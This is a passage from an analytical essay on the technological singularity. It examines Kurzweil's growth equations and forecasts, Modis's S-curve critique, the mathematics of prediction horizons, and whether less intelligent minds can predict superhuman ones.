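This is hyperbolic growth. If knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 7% a year, it becomes infinite after about 14 years when ε is 1, after 143 years when it is 0.1, and after more than 1,400 years when it is 0.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the same equation while discussing Vinge's idea with Kurzweil. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) says he was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

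Kurzweil's equations leave out a feedback that he himself describes. In step 3, spending rises because the technology has become more cost-effective, and in the appendix he says that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. But N in his equations still depends only on the date.

In the appendix, Kurzweil considers exponents above 1 but rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy seem finite, and because he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. In the discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he added that he saw no good theoretical grounds for such an exponent.

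Kurzweil's appeal to finite resources doesn't justify preferring his double exponential to hyperbolic growth. Because resources are finite, knowledge can't become infinite, so the hyperbolic formula must fail at some point before T. But a double exponential also outgrows any finite supply of matter, and Kurzweil accepts that his own curve will bend when computation nears its physical limits. If he can use his formula until it fails, someone who prefers hyperbolic growth can do the same. The choice must then rest on the data, but the two curves can look much alike over a limited period far from T.

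Positive feedback from knowledge to resources can be too weak to bring a finite-time singularity, so Sandberg in turn goes a little too far when he says that any such feedback would. Kurzweil proposed a weaker kind, based on the value of networks. He argues that a network's value to each member grows only as the logarithm of the number of members. Applied to knowledge, this gives W′ = W + W ln W, whose solution is again a double exponential. Squaring the logarithm, however, is enough to produce a finite-time singularity, as Sandberg's own review shows.

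### Modis and the milestones

The computing data cover only about a century, but Kurzweil wants to show acceleration over billions of years, so he uses lists of major events, such as the first cells, stone tools, writing and the personal computer. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, from a gap of two billion years after the origin of life to a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

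He could be accused of picking events to fit the line. He answers in the 2005 chapter that the choice doesn't matter, because fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan all show the same acceleration. Disagreements among the lists make the line thicker but leave it straight. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events into 28 clusters, or "canonical milestones". Kurzweil says this grouping removes most of the noise.

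Modis rejected the conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) calls Kurzweil's book one of the most serious publications on the subject, but accuses him of "para-science" for neither checking his data carefully nor estimating its uncertainties. According to Sandberg, Modis also objected that the lists of milestones are not independent of one another. Two of the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart bear Modis's name. Modis had estimated how much complexity each milestone added, assuming that bigger steps follow one another more quickly, and found that a single large S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. If he is right, change is now about as fast as it will ever be. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so we can't tell from the milestones alone whether Kurzweil or Modis is correct.

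Combining fifteen lists averages out errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the lists share. The people who drew them up all lived at roughly the same time, and, as Sandberg notes, we have more information about recent events and tend to find them more dramatic. A medieval scholar asked for the turning points of history would probably have placed most of them in the centuries just before his own.

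Life began about four billion years ago, and the gap before the next event on the line was about half that long. The personal computer was nearly thirty years old in 2005, and the gap that followed it was also about half that long. If every gap is half the time remaining until 2005, the gaps shrink to nothing in 2005. The line therefore puts a finite-time singularity at the moment when someone draws the chart, and someone who drew the same line in 1905 would have put the singularity in 1905.

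Kevin Drum, who reviewed the book in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended Kurzweil's line towards the present. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, used the extension against Kurzweil. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid". He said that a straight line can be extended only when time is plotted on a linear scale, and even then only after checking that new paradigms are available to support it. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that there *has been* acceleration.

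This is a fair answer to Drum, but it makes the charts much less useful. They can't support a date for the singularity or show that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Kurzweil says another chart in the book, with a linear time scale, may be suitable for extrapolation. His forecasts have to rest on charts of that kind, which cover roughly the last century of technology. The billions of years before that are little more than an illustration.

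### The rupture and the "knee"

Kurzweil says the singularity "has many faces". In the 2005 chapter he describes it as a future period of very rapid change, the culmination of people's merger with their technology, and the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve. He connects these descriptions through the idea of a rupture. He writes that before the middle of the century, growth will be so steep that it will appear to tear "the fabric of human history". He adds that growth rates will remain finite, and that the rupture is how things will look to "unenhanced biological humanity".

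For Kurzweil, then, the rupture depends on the observer. People whose minds speed up along with their technology would see a smooth curve, and only unenhanced people would see a break in history. Vinge also expects superhuman minds, but he treats their arrival as an event whether or not it surprises anyone.

If the curve is smooth, it is not clear why the break should come at one time rather than another. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the period charted. Suppose that a capability doubles every decade and stands at 1 in 2000. On a chart of the twentieth century, with a vertical axis that runs up to 1, the curve is nearly flat for decades and seems to bend upwards around 1970. On a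 chart of the twenty-first century, with an axis that runs up to 1,024, the curve has exactly the same shape but seems to bend around 2070.

No exponential curve has a knee, because e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt). Moving along the curve by any interval s multiplies every height by the same number, and relabelling the vertical axis undoes this. The apparent knee depends on where the chart ends. Double exponential growth doesn't supply a knee either, because its growth rate is an ordinary exponential, which has none.

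Kelly stressed this point in a note added when he reposted The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* twenty years later, writing that a technological singularity will always seem about to happen and so "never comes". Kurzweil's 2006 reply to the original essay concedes that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but maintains that growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". The early Internet's growth from 10,000 computers to 80,000 interested only a few thousand scientists, while its later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed how people lived, although the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

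In this example, the knee comes from the size of the human population, which makes 80 million computers transformative but is not on the curve. In any forecast of this kind, the curve can give the date on which technology will reach a certain level, but someone has to choose that level and explain why it matters.

Modis interprets the knee differently in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He holds that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and that the knee is where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential. From there, he says, only about one order of magnitude of growth remains. The simplest S-curve, for example, is 10% below its matching exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, so it can grow another tenfold. Kurzweil would agree that growth within any single paradigm levels off this way. He and Modis disagree about whether the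 next S-curve will start in time, and Modis's calculation assumes that there is only one.

### What should happen in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* he speaks of a "valid" test and equates passing it with human levels of intelligence. In his 2005 book he estimates that reproducing what the brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He admits that hardware isn't enough. For the software, he relies on scientists working out how the brain operates, using scanners whose resolution doubles every year.

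The singularity itself he puts in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation from the book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. At a trillion dollars of spending a year, each year's new computers will roughly equal all those brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

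Kurzweil says that the early 2030s won't be the singularity, because our intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He applies the term instead to a billionfold increase in the intelligence of civilisation, which he described in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* as such a profound transformation "that we call it a singularity".

AI Impacts sees no reason why a billion should be the right number. Doubling the world's total intelligence every year sounds disruptive enough. A billion might be an upper bound, a level by which something drastic must already have happened, but then 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity rather than the expected one.

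How much the choice matters can be worked out from the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the history of computing. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the new machines would reach a thousand times the capacity of all human brains around 2034, a million times around 2042, a billion times around 2049 and a trillion times around 2055. The billionfold date is four years after 2045 but matches the appendix, which also gives 2049 as the year $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second.

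Kurzweil's projected growth is so fast that raising the threshold from a thousand to a trillion delays the date by only about two decades. He makes the same point about his estimate of the brain's capacity, where even a large error would shift the forecast by fairly few years. His date for a given amount of computing is therefore robust, but this doesn't show that history will appear to break when computing reaches that amount.

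AI Impacts also notes that the calculation compares all living brains with the computers made in one year, when it should use the total stock of computers. This changes little if computers last only a few years. The argument about software has a more serious gap. Kurzweil says that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but he never shows how much understanding is needed or how many years it will take to get there, so he can't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

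In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of "around 2045" but described the event differently. He predicted that people would connect their brains to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. His 2005 threshold was a factor of a billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one applied to a year's output of computers and the later one to each person's brain, but the change again suggests that he is surer of the date than of the threshold.

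The curve has also changed, and the 2024 introduction presents computing power per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That works out to a doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the one-year doublings he reported in 2001, yet he says we have "kept on schedule". According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he also still gives 2029 as the date for both human-level intelligence and artificial general intelligence.

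### Looking past the event horizon

For a while, Kurzweil nearly shared the view that nobody can see past the singularity. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with machines overtaking human intelligence, and later said that he had found it difficult to look beyond this "event horizon". By the 2001 essay he had rejected the idea that we can't make sense of what lies beyond it, writing that we have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the singularity. The 2005 book repeats the passage and adds that he finds looking beyond the horizon "difficult, although not impossible". In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he mentions people who think it impossible to characterise human life after the singularity, and then says that what that life will be like is exactly his question.

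Kurzweil expects that before 2100, non-biological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He expects people to spend most of their time in virtual reality. Machines will devotedly serve those who refuse enhancement, using only a trivial part of their thinking to do so. In his view, the civilisation will still be human because its machines will descend from human designs.

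Kurzweil bases his estimate of computing power on his curves, which may not be reliable, but even if they are, they are not evidence that the machines would serve anyone. For that claim, he relies on the machines' descent from us and the reverence he expects them to feel for their biological heritage. Descent is weak evidence, since people descend from apes and have not devoted themselves to serving the remaining apes.

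Kurzweil's most careful defence is in his reply to Kelly. He says there that "singularity" is a metaphor drawn from the event horizon around a black hole, not from a point of infinity. We effectively cannot see past the horizon from outside, but we can infer what it is like inside, and he thinks we can do the same for history. Physicists can make this inference about black holes because they have a theory that still holds at the horizon. A forecaster would need a theory of minds or societies that holds on both sides of the singularity. Kurzweil's candidate can only be the law of accelerating returns, which at best predicts how much computing power there will be, not what anyone will do with it.

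In the 2024 book, Kurzweil changes the metaphor, basing it on the point where a function is undefined and on the centre of a black hole. He still denies that growth will become infinite, and says he uses the word "singularity" because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence". He expects people to improve their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens. This is close to what Lorrey told Vinge in 1998, that the horizon moves back as people become more intelligent. Kurzweil doesn't share Vinge's worry that anyone who becomes that intelligent will no longer be the same person.

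Kurzweil goes further in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, which discusses both books. He describes the singularity as the point where "we no longer have control of AI", and says that in physics the term means something so far beyond our understanding that "we can't even imagine what will happen". This is almost what Vinge told *Wired*, and it is hard to reconcile with the replies of 2001 and 2006. Kurzweil still predicts an outcome, since the same article reports his belief that people will merge with AI and become far more intelligent.

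## What a prediction horizon is, and which kinds of growth produce one

Vinge and Kurzweil have each said that nobody can imagine life after the singularity, yet each has also described it. Part of the problem is that such claims don't specify who is predicting, what they want to know and how accurate the answer has to be. Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, pointed out that every prediction involves an observer who estimates particular quantities a certain time ahead. The prediction horizon therefore depends on both the observer and the quantity.

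### Whose forecast, of what, and how accurate

Take a forecaster with certain knowledge and methods, a quantity she wants to predict, and a way of scoring her errors. Let E(h) be her average error at lead time h. Let E₀ be the average error of someone who knows how the quantity usually behaves but nothing about its present state. Her prediction horizon is the lead time at which E(h) rises to E₀ and stays there. Beyond it, her knowledge of the present no longer improves her predictions.

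For temperature, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average for the time of year. A weather forecaster's error is much smaller than E₀ for tomorrow, but barely smaller for a day three weeks away. Forecasts stop being useful at a shorter range for a farmer who needs the temperature to within two degrees, because that standard is stricter than beating the average.

The definition is harder to apply to a world of superhuman minds, because nobody has a record of how such worlds usually behave. Ignorance then has to mean something like giving equal weight to every outcome on a list, so the horizon depends partly on how the list is drawn up. Ignorance is still easy to improve on, and a forecaster with good reasons to rule out half the list has not yet reached her horizon.

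The choice of which quantity to predict matters just as much. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee, but limits this claim with an analogy. A terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode or what legislators will do afterwards, but anyone can predict devastation and anguished arguments on social media. By contrast, the model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives a date for the singularity but describes the event only in qualitative terms.

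At least four things can produce a prediction horizon: small causes with large effects, a model used outside its range, change too fast to absorb, and actors more intelligent than the forecaster. They behave differently over time, so it matters which one someone means.

### Small causes with large effects

In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", where influences "too small to be taken account of by a finite being" have very important results. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a little word that starts a war. He wrote that on a watershed, a tiny deviation decides which of two valleys we go down, and prediction becomes impossible.

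Maxwell's watershed is only a narrow strip of ground. Before the rock rolls, an observer can see that there are two valleys, and once it is rolling she can tell roughly where it will stop. Bostrom suggested something similar in his reply to Vinge, which *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes. He thought there might be a fairly small number of possible worlds after the singularity, and that history would probably settle into one of them. A forecaster could then know the possible outcomes without knowing which one would happen.

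Maxwell also believed that every being above a certain rank has singular points, and "the higher the rank the more of them" (quoted in Platonic Realms' *Portrait of James Clerk Maxwell*). If he was right, a world of superhuman minds would be harder to predict than ours even if nothing in it grew quickly. But the remark is an aphorism, and intelligent beings also remove singular points, for instance by clearing loose rocks and stamping out sparks.

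The modern version of Maxwell's idea is chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points drift apart exponentially. If δ₀ is the error in measuring the starting point, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly errors grow. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecasts last until

h = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement helps very little, because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example in which an object's position each second is the square of its last position, minus 1.9. If the object starts at 0.5 metres and the measurement error is a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this only to 74 seconds, or about four extra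 seconds for each tenfold improvement. The finest measurement that physics allows would make the forecast last about three times as long as the original 49 seconds. The paper also cites weather studies that put the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, and it takes this limit to apply to any intelligence.

The paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. In its own example, even a poor measurement is enough to predict that the object will stay between −2 and 2, and for some purposes that is enough. Errors also grow at very different speeds in different systems. The planets' motion is chaotic, but errors in predicting it grow so slowly that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. And planning often requires less foresight than the paper assumes, since a pilot in gusty air can correct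 each deviation as it happens without having predicted it.

Chaos alone doesn't make any date special. If the weather has a prediction horizon of two weeks, the horizon was two weeks in 1900 and will be two weeks in 2100. To connect chaos with the singularity, one has to show that technological change makes the chaos worse. Kay Hamacher tried to show this in a chapter of *The future of life and the future of our civilization*. According to Sandberg, Hamacher objected that the growth equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil left out competition and problems of coordination, and offered a model of a market instead.

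In Hamacher's model, the quantity on sale determines the price, producers use that price to decide how much to make next, and the cycle repeats. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, the market may settle down, swing regularly between glut and shortage, or become chaotic. When it is chaotic, its Lyapunov exponent sets a prediction horizon. He then varied the curves to imitate new products replacing old ones, and found that this made a horizon more likely.

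So faster technological turnover might shorten people's foresight without any superhuman minds. But a market with two rules is much simpler than a whole civilisation, and real producers learn to expect gluts. Hamacher's is the only model of a prediction horizon in Sandberg's review. Sandberg isn't surprised that there are so few, since experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without singularities. He adds that historical growth data probably can't support or refute such models.

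### Models outside their range

Chislenko and his son once worked out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. The rule had fitted a small child's growth well enough, but it failed later because it left out whatever makes children stop growing.

A forecaster who relies on such a rule has a horizon at the point where the rule stops holding, whether or not she knows it. Eugene Leitl, in an email exchange quoted by Hanson (2000) in *Re: Financial singularity*, wrote that every physical system sooner or later leaves the conditions in which a given equation fits, and somebody then has to invent another. He thought this worth noting but said it happens all the time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites the same interpretation of the infinities in hyperbolic growth, as points where a model no longer applies.

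World population is the best example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to it and put the date at which the curve became infinite in the title of their paper, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Population stopped following the curve in the 1970s. The physicist Sergey Kapitza later removed the infinity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction. In his version, as Sandberg reports it, population growth passes its inflexion point around 2000. The first formula allowed no forecast beyond 2026, but the second did. Both described the same world, so the horizon came from the formula. A better theory can remove a horizon of this kind, but not one caused by chaos.

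### Fast change and smarter actors

A forecaster needs time to collect facts, and the facts go out of date. If she takes a year to prepare a forecast and the world changes so much in that year that her facts no longer apply, the forecast is useless. This can happen even if every step of the change is simple and she could have understood it with more time.

Faster technology may not produce this effect, though. In *What is Social Acceleration*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes the deliberate speeding up of particular processes, such as transport or computing, from faster change in social life itself, as when people switch jobs, partners or political parties more often. Computers might become a thousand times faster while family life changed no faster than before. Forecasts of chip speeds and of marriages would then have quite different horizons.

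Two members of the Extropians email list disagreed about how the two rates are connected. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney predicted that laboratories would produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear", with some people rushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which society absorbs change had long been one of the limits on economic growth. If Hanson is right, slow absorption makes forecasting somewhat easier, because new ideas don't change society until it absorbs them. It helps less if machines can put ideas into practice without waiting for people.

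Actors more intelligent than the forecaster limit her in another way. Before they exist, they affect only her forecasts about the time after they arrive. Once they exist, she might be unable to predict even next week in any matter they control, however slowly the world is changing. Vinge's account depends on this limit, and how severe it is depends on how much a less intelligent mind can work out about a more intelligent one.

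### An illustration: seeing through a fixed amount of change

The way rapid change limits foresight depends on the kind of growth. Suppose a forecaster can foresee a fixed amount of change, C, however long it takes to happen. Nobody has measured C, and a "year of progress" is a vague unit, so the example only illustrates how growth laws differ.

Measure C in years of progress at today's rate, and let it be 20. If progress never sped up, she could always see 20 years ahead. Now let the rate be 1 today and e^(kt) after t years. Standing at year t, she can see ahead for a span H during which the change adds up to C:

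(e^(k(t+H)) − e^(kt))/k = C

Solving for H gives

H = (1/k) ln(1 + kCe^(−kt))

If the rate doubles every decade, she can see about 12.5 years ahead today. After 30 years she can see 2.3 years ahead, after 50 years about seven months, and after a century about a week. She sees less and less far ahead, but the furthest date she can see, t + H, keeps moving forward without limit, so every date eventually comes into view. She will be able to see the date 50 years from now a little less than eight months before it arrives.

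In hyperbolic growth, let the rate be T/(T − t), which is also 1 today but becomes infinite at year T. The same reasoning gives

H = (T − t)(1 − e^(−C/T))

She can always see the same fraction of the way to T. If T is 60, the fraction is about 28%.

| Years from now | Visible span, exponential growth | Visible span, hyperbolic growth with T = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 years | 17 years |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 8.5 years |
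| 50 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| 59 | 4 months | 3.4 months |

For most of this period she can see further ahead under hyperbolic growth, because this particular hyperbola rises slowly at first. But she can never see past year 60 with any finite C, because an infinite amount of change lies between her and that date. Under exponential growth, the distance she can see ahead shrinks, but the latest date she can foresee keeps moving later, with no fixed limit like year 60.

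The rate of change can become infinite without creating a wall. If the rate rose as √(T/(T − t)), it would still become infinite at year 60, but the total change up to then would be only 120 years' worth. She would see as far as year 60 about twenty months before it arrived, though the formula is undefined for later dates.

The wall also depends on growth being continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* notes that the discrete versions of its models, which typically represent real systems better, have no singularity. The simple hyperbola 20/(20 − t), for example, comes from the rule X′ = X²/20. If X grows by X²/20 once a year instead of continuously, it reaches only 9.6 in year 20, when the hyperbola is undefined, and about 2,070 in year 25. Growth this fast would still leave our forecaster able to see almost no distance ahead. But the amount of change between her and any date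 is finite, so every date eventually comes into view.

Physics gives another reason to doubt that growth will reach infinity at a certain date. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion, though with a high exponent. A growth formula that reaches infinity at a certain date probably fails before then, as von Foerster's did. But a forecaster may not be able to tell in advance which kind of growth is under way. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* claims that today's exponential trends are fully consistent with the finite-time singularity in its model.

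Whether the horizon shrinks can depend on how one counts change. Suppose that the forecaster can see through two doublings of the rate of progress, however large they are. If the rate doubles every decade, she can always see 20 years ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate doubles whenever the time left before T halves, so two doublings take her only three quarters of the way to T, and she still cannot see past it.

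Kurzweil effectively counts doublings when he extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart. He has no reason to think that he will be able to predict computing power less far ahead as computers improve. Someone predicting what people will do with those computers has a harder task if each doubling brings more new products and institutions than the one before. The two can accept the same growth curve and correctly reach different conclusions about how far ahead they can predict.

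### Horizons that recede

The illustration assumes that C never improves. Lorrey rejected that assumption when he told the Extropians list that the singularity is really a horizon. He drew a chart on which the curve of progress bunches up as people advance, while their ability to see along it expands to compensate. On such a chart, he wrote, the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future". He added that people who fell too many software generations behind would become obsolete.

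In the formula, Lorrey's two effects cancel exactly if C grows as fast as the rate of progress. If both double every decade, the forecaster can always see 12.5 years ahead. If C doubles only every twenty years, her horizon shrinks to about three years after half a century, compared with seven months if C stays fixed. Lorrey gives no reason why C should keep pace with progress. Under hyperbolic growth, no finite increase in C would let her see past the date when the rate of progress becomes infinite.

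Chislenko preferred the name "Concept Horizon" to "singularity", because a horizon implies an observer, allows many possible points of entry and can never be reached. He thought that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of modern civilisation and the future would go on confusing them about as much as it does now. He also expected large research organisations might build better and better models of the whole system and predict it better than anyone had before. If so, a civilisation's best forecasters could see further ahead while most of its citizens saw less and less. Vinge accepted the term "horizon" for people who had become greater than human, though he doubted that they would still be the same people.

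### Which conceptions can be true together

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims of his three schools support one another, and he is right if "support" means that each makes the others more likely. Technology that speeds up its own development should bring smarter minds sooner. Those minds can build still smarter ones, which speeds up technology again and makes the future stranger. But no core claim implies another. In one of Sandberg's models, for example, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence without accelerating, by growing the same amount each year.

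Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict between the strong claims with someone who extends Moore's law past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to guess what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would be much faster once the designers thought at the speed of transistors. If they thought ten times faster from 2050 on, and nothing else slowed them down, the computers due in 2099 would arrive around 2055.

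The example works only because it assumes that smarter-than-human minds will exist before 2099. Extending Moore's law for five years, to a date before they exist, contradicts neither the Event Horizon school nor the Intelligence Explosion school. The example also doesn't show that the two schools contradict each other. They do, but only because the Event Horizon school says the future after superhuman minds is "absolutely" unpredictable, while the Intelligence Explosion school predicts that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits. If the Event Horizon school claimed only that we can't know what such minds will choose to do, it could accept a forecast of how capable they will become.

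The same repair reconciles much of Vinge with much of Kurzweil. Kurzweil's curve for computing power could hold until superhuman minds arrive, and progress after that could be "qualitatively less understandable", as Vinge put it in 1998. Kurzweil could be right about the date even if things are "completely unknowable" after that point, as Vinge claims. We would then know when the singularity will happen but not what will follow, the reverse of the terrorist's bomb. The rupture that Kurzweil expects unenhanced people to experience is also compatible with Vinge's singularity, but it has a different cause. In the illustration it is a gradual loss of foresight with no particular date, while Vinge's singularity is an event. Unenhanced people might suffer both.

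Vinge and Kurzweil make incompatible predictions about the pace of progress after superhuman machines arrive. In Kurzweil's account, machines take over from human brains and keep progress accelerating, so their arrival need not change the existing trend. Vinge expected progress to become much faster once superhuman minds were directing it. If Vinge is right, Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in this century is far too low.

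Kurzweil's descriptions of life after the singularity are harder to reconcile with a prediction horizon. His belief that machines will devotedly serve people who refuse enhancement contradicts the claim that life after the singularity is "completely unknowable", though not Vinge's 1998 wording.

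## Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

Whether Kurzweil has any right to say how superhuman machines will behave depends on how much a less intelligent mind can work out about a more intelligent one. Many people think it can work out nothing, for a reason that Yudkowsky made the strong claim of his Event Horizon school. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Superhuman minds will exist, and from then on their choices will shape events.
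2. To predict a mind's choices, a forecaster must be at least as able as that mind.
3. No unenhanced person is as able as a superhuman mind.
4. So no unenhanced person can predict events once superhuman minds exist.

Premise 3 is true by definition. But the conclusion also needs the rarely stated premise that nobody can predict events without predicting the choices behind them, and that premise is the weakest part of the argument.

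Most of the objections date from 1998. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea because conversations about it seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them before the argument moved to the Extropians list. Vinge remarked in his replies that his critics usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. The 1998 commenters objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

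### Would superhuman minds run everything?

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, assumed for the sake of argument that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades, but he thought it highly questionable that these machines would become "dominant", meaning that they would seize control of every area where people care about being in charge. Intelligence need not bring a desire to rule or a talent for it. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. People and bacteria can each reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one means by dominant. Nielsen thought that if superhuman machines settled into a niche that people don't want, human life elsewhere would be no more or less predictable than before.

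Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he warned that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the world. Even one superhuman mind could disrupt human affairs if it took an interest in them, whatever the others preferred. Minds that had no wish to live among us could also change our lives, as people have changed the lives of many bacteria with antibiotics.

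The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but doubted that everything would change within weeks of their passing it. Even a very fast mind has to wait for the results of experiments, and it needs money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work.

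When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and no longer depend much on the people left behind. If so, the institutions More describes would slow things down only for a time. That delay could still help a forecaster who knows how long it takes to build a factory or pass a law. Premise 1 is therefore true to different degrees for different subjects, and the prediction horizon might arrive years earlier for chip design than for family law.

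### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual support for premise 2 comes from chess. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The condition is important because anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superhuman mind could not surprise them with a better move.

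A reader of that entry objected, correctly in principle, that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce a single second of its play. The rule therefore depends on how much time and help the forecaster has. The rule also applies to weak superhumanity, because a human-like mind running a million times faster would have acted long before anyone could retrace its thoughts.

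Even so, a spectator who can't find the moves can often predict the result. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised the rating system that chess players use. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, her expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points this gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. With 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, which means that the stronger player wins at least 98 games in 100.

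Suppose the spectator is remarkably good and guesses nine in ten of the stronger player's moves. In a game of 40 moves, she would get them all right only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). She can be almost certain who will win and still be very unlikely to predict all the winner's moves. If the gap between the players widens, she becomes surer of the result, but her guesses at the moves get no better.

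This refutes the unstated premise as a general rule, because it shows that someone can predict an event without predicting the choices that lead to it. It doesn't show that anyone could be equally confident about a world of superhuman minds. Elo ratings come from the results of past games, and a new kind of mind has no past results in business or war. Chess also has fixed rules, only three possible results, and players whose goals everybody knows.

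### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains why such predictions work. Yudkowsky doesn't play chess well enough to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he believes the game will end in one of the vast number of winning positions for Kasparov.

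His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. People normally predict by working forwards from the present, but he can predict the arrival without knowing where the journey begins.

He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. The goal matters most, because if the friend secretly wants to go to the beach, driving well and knowing the streets thoroughly only make it more certain that they will miss the plane.

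Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how our predictions change as we come to think an agent more intelligent. We become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The entry uses a thought experiment to argue that we are not "epistemically helpless" about minds greater than our own.

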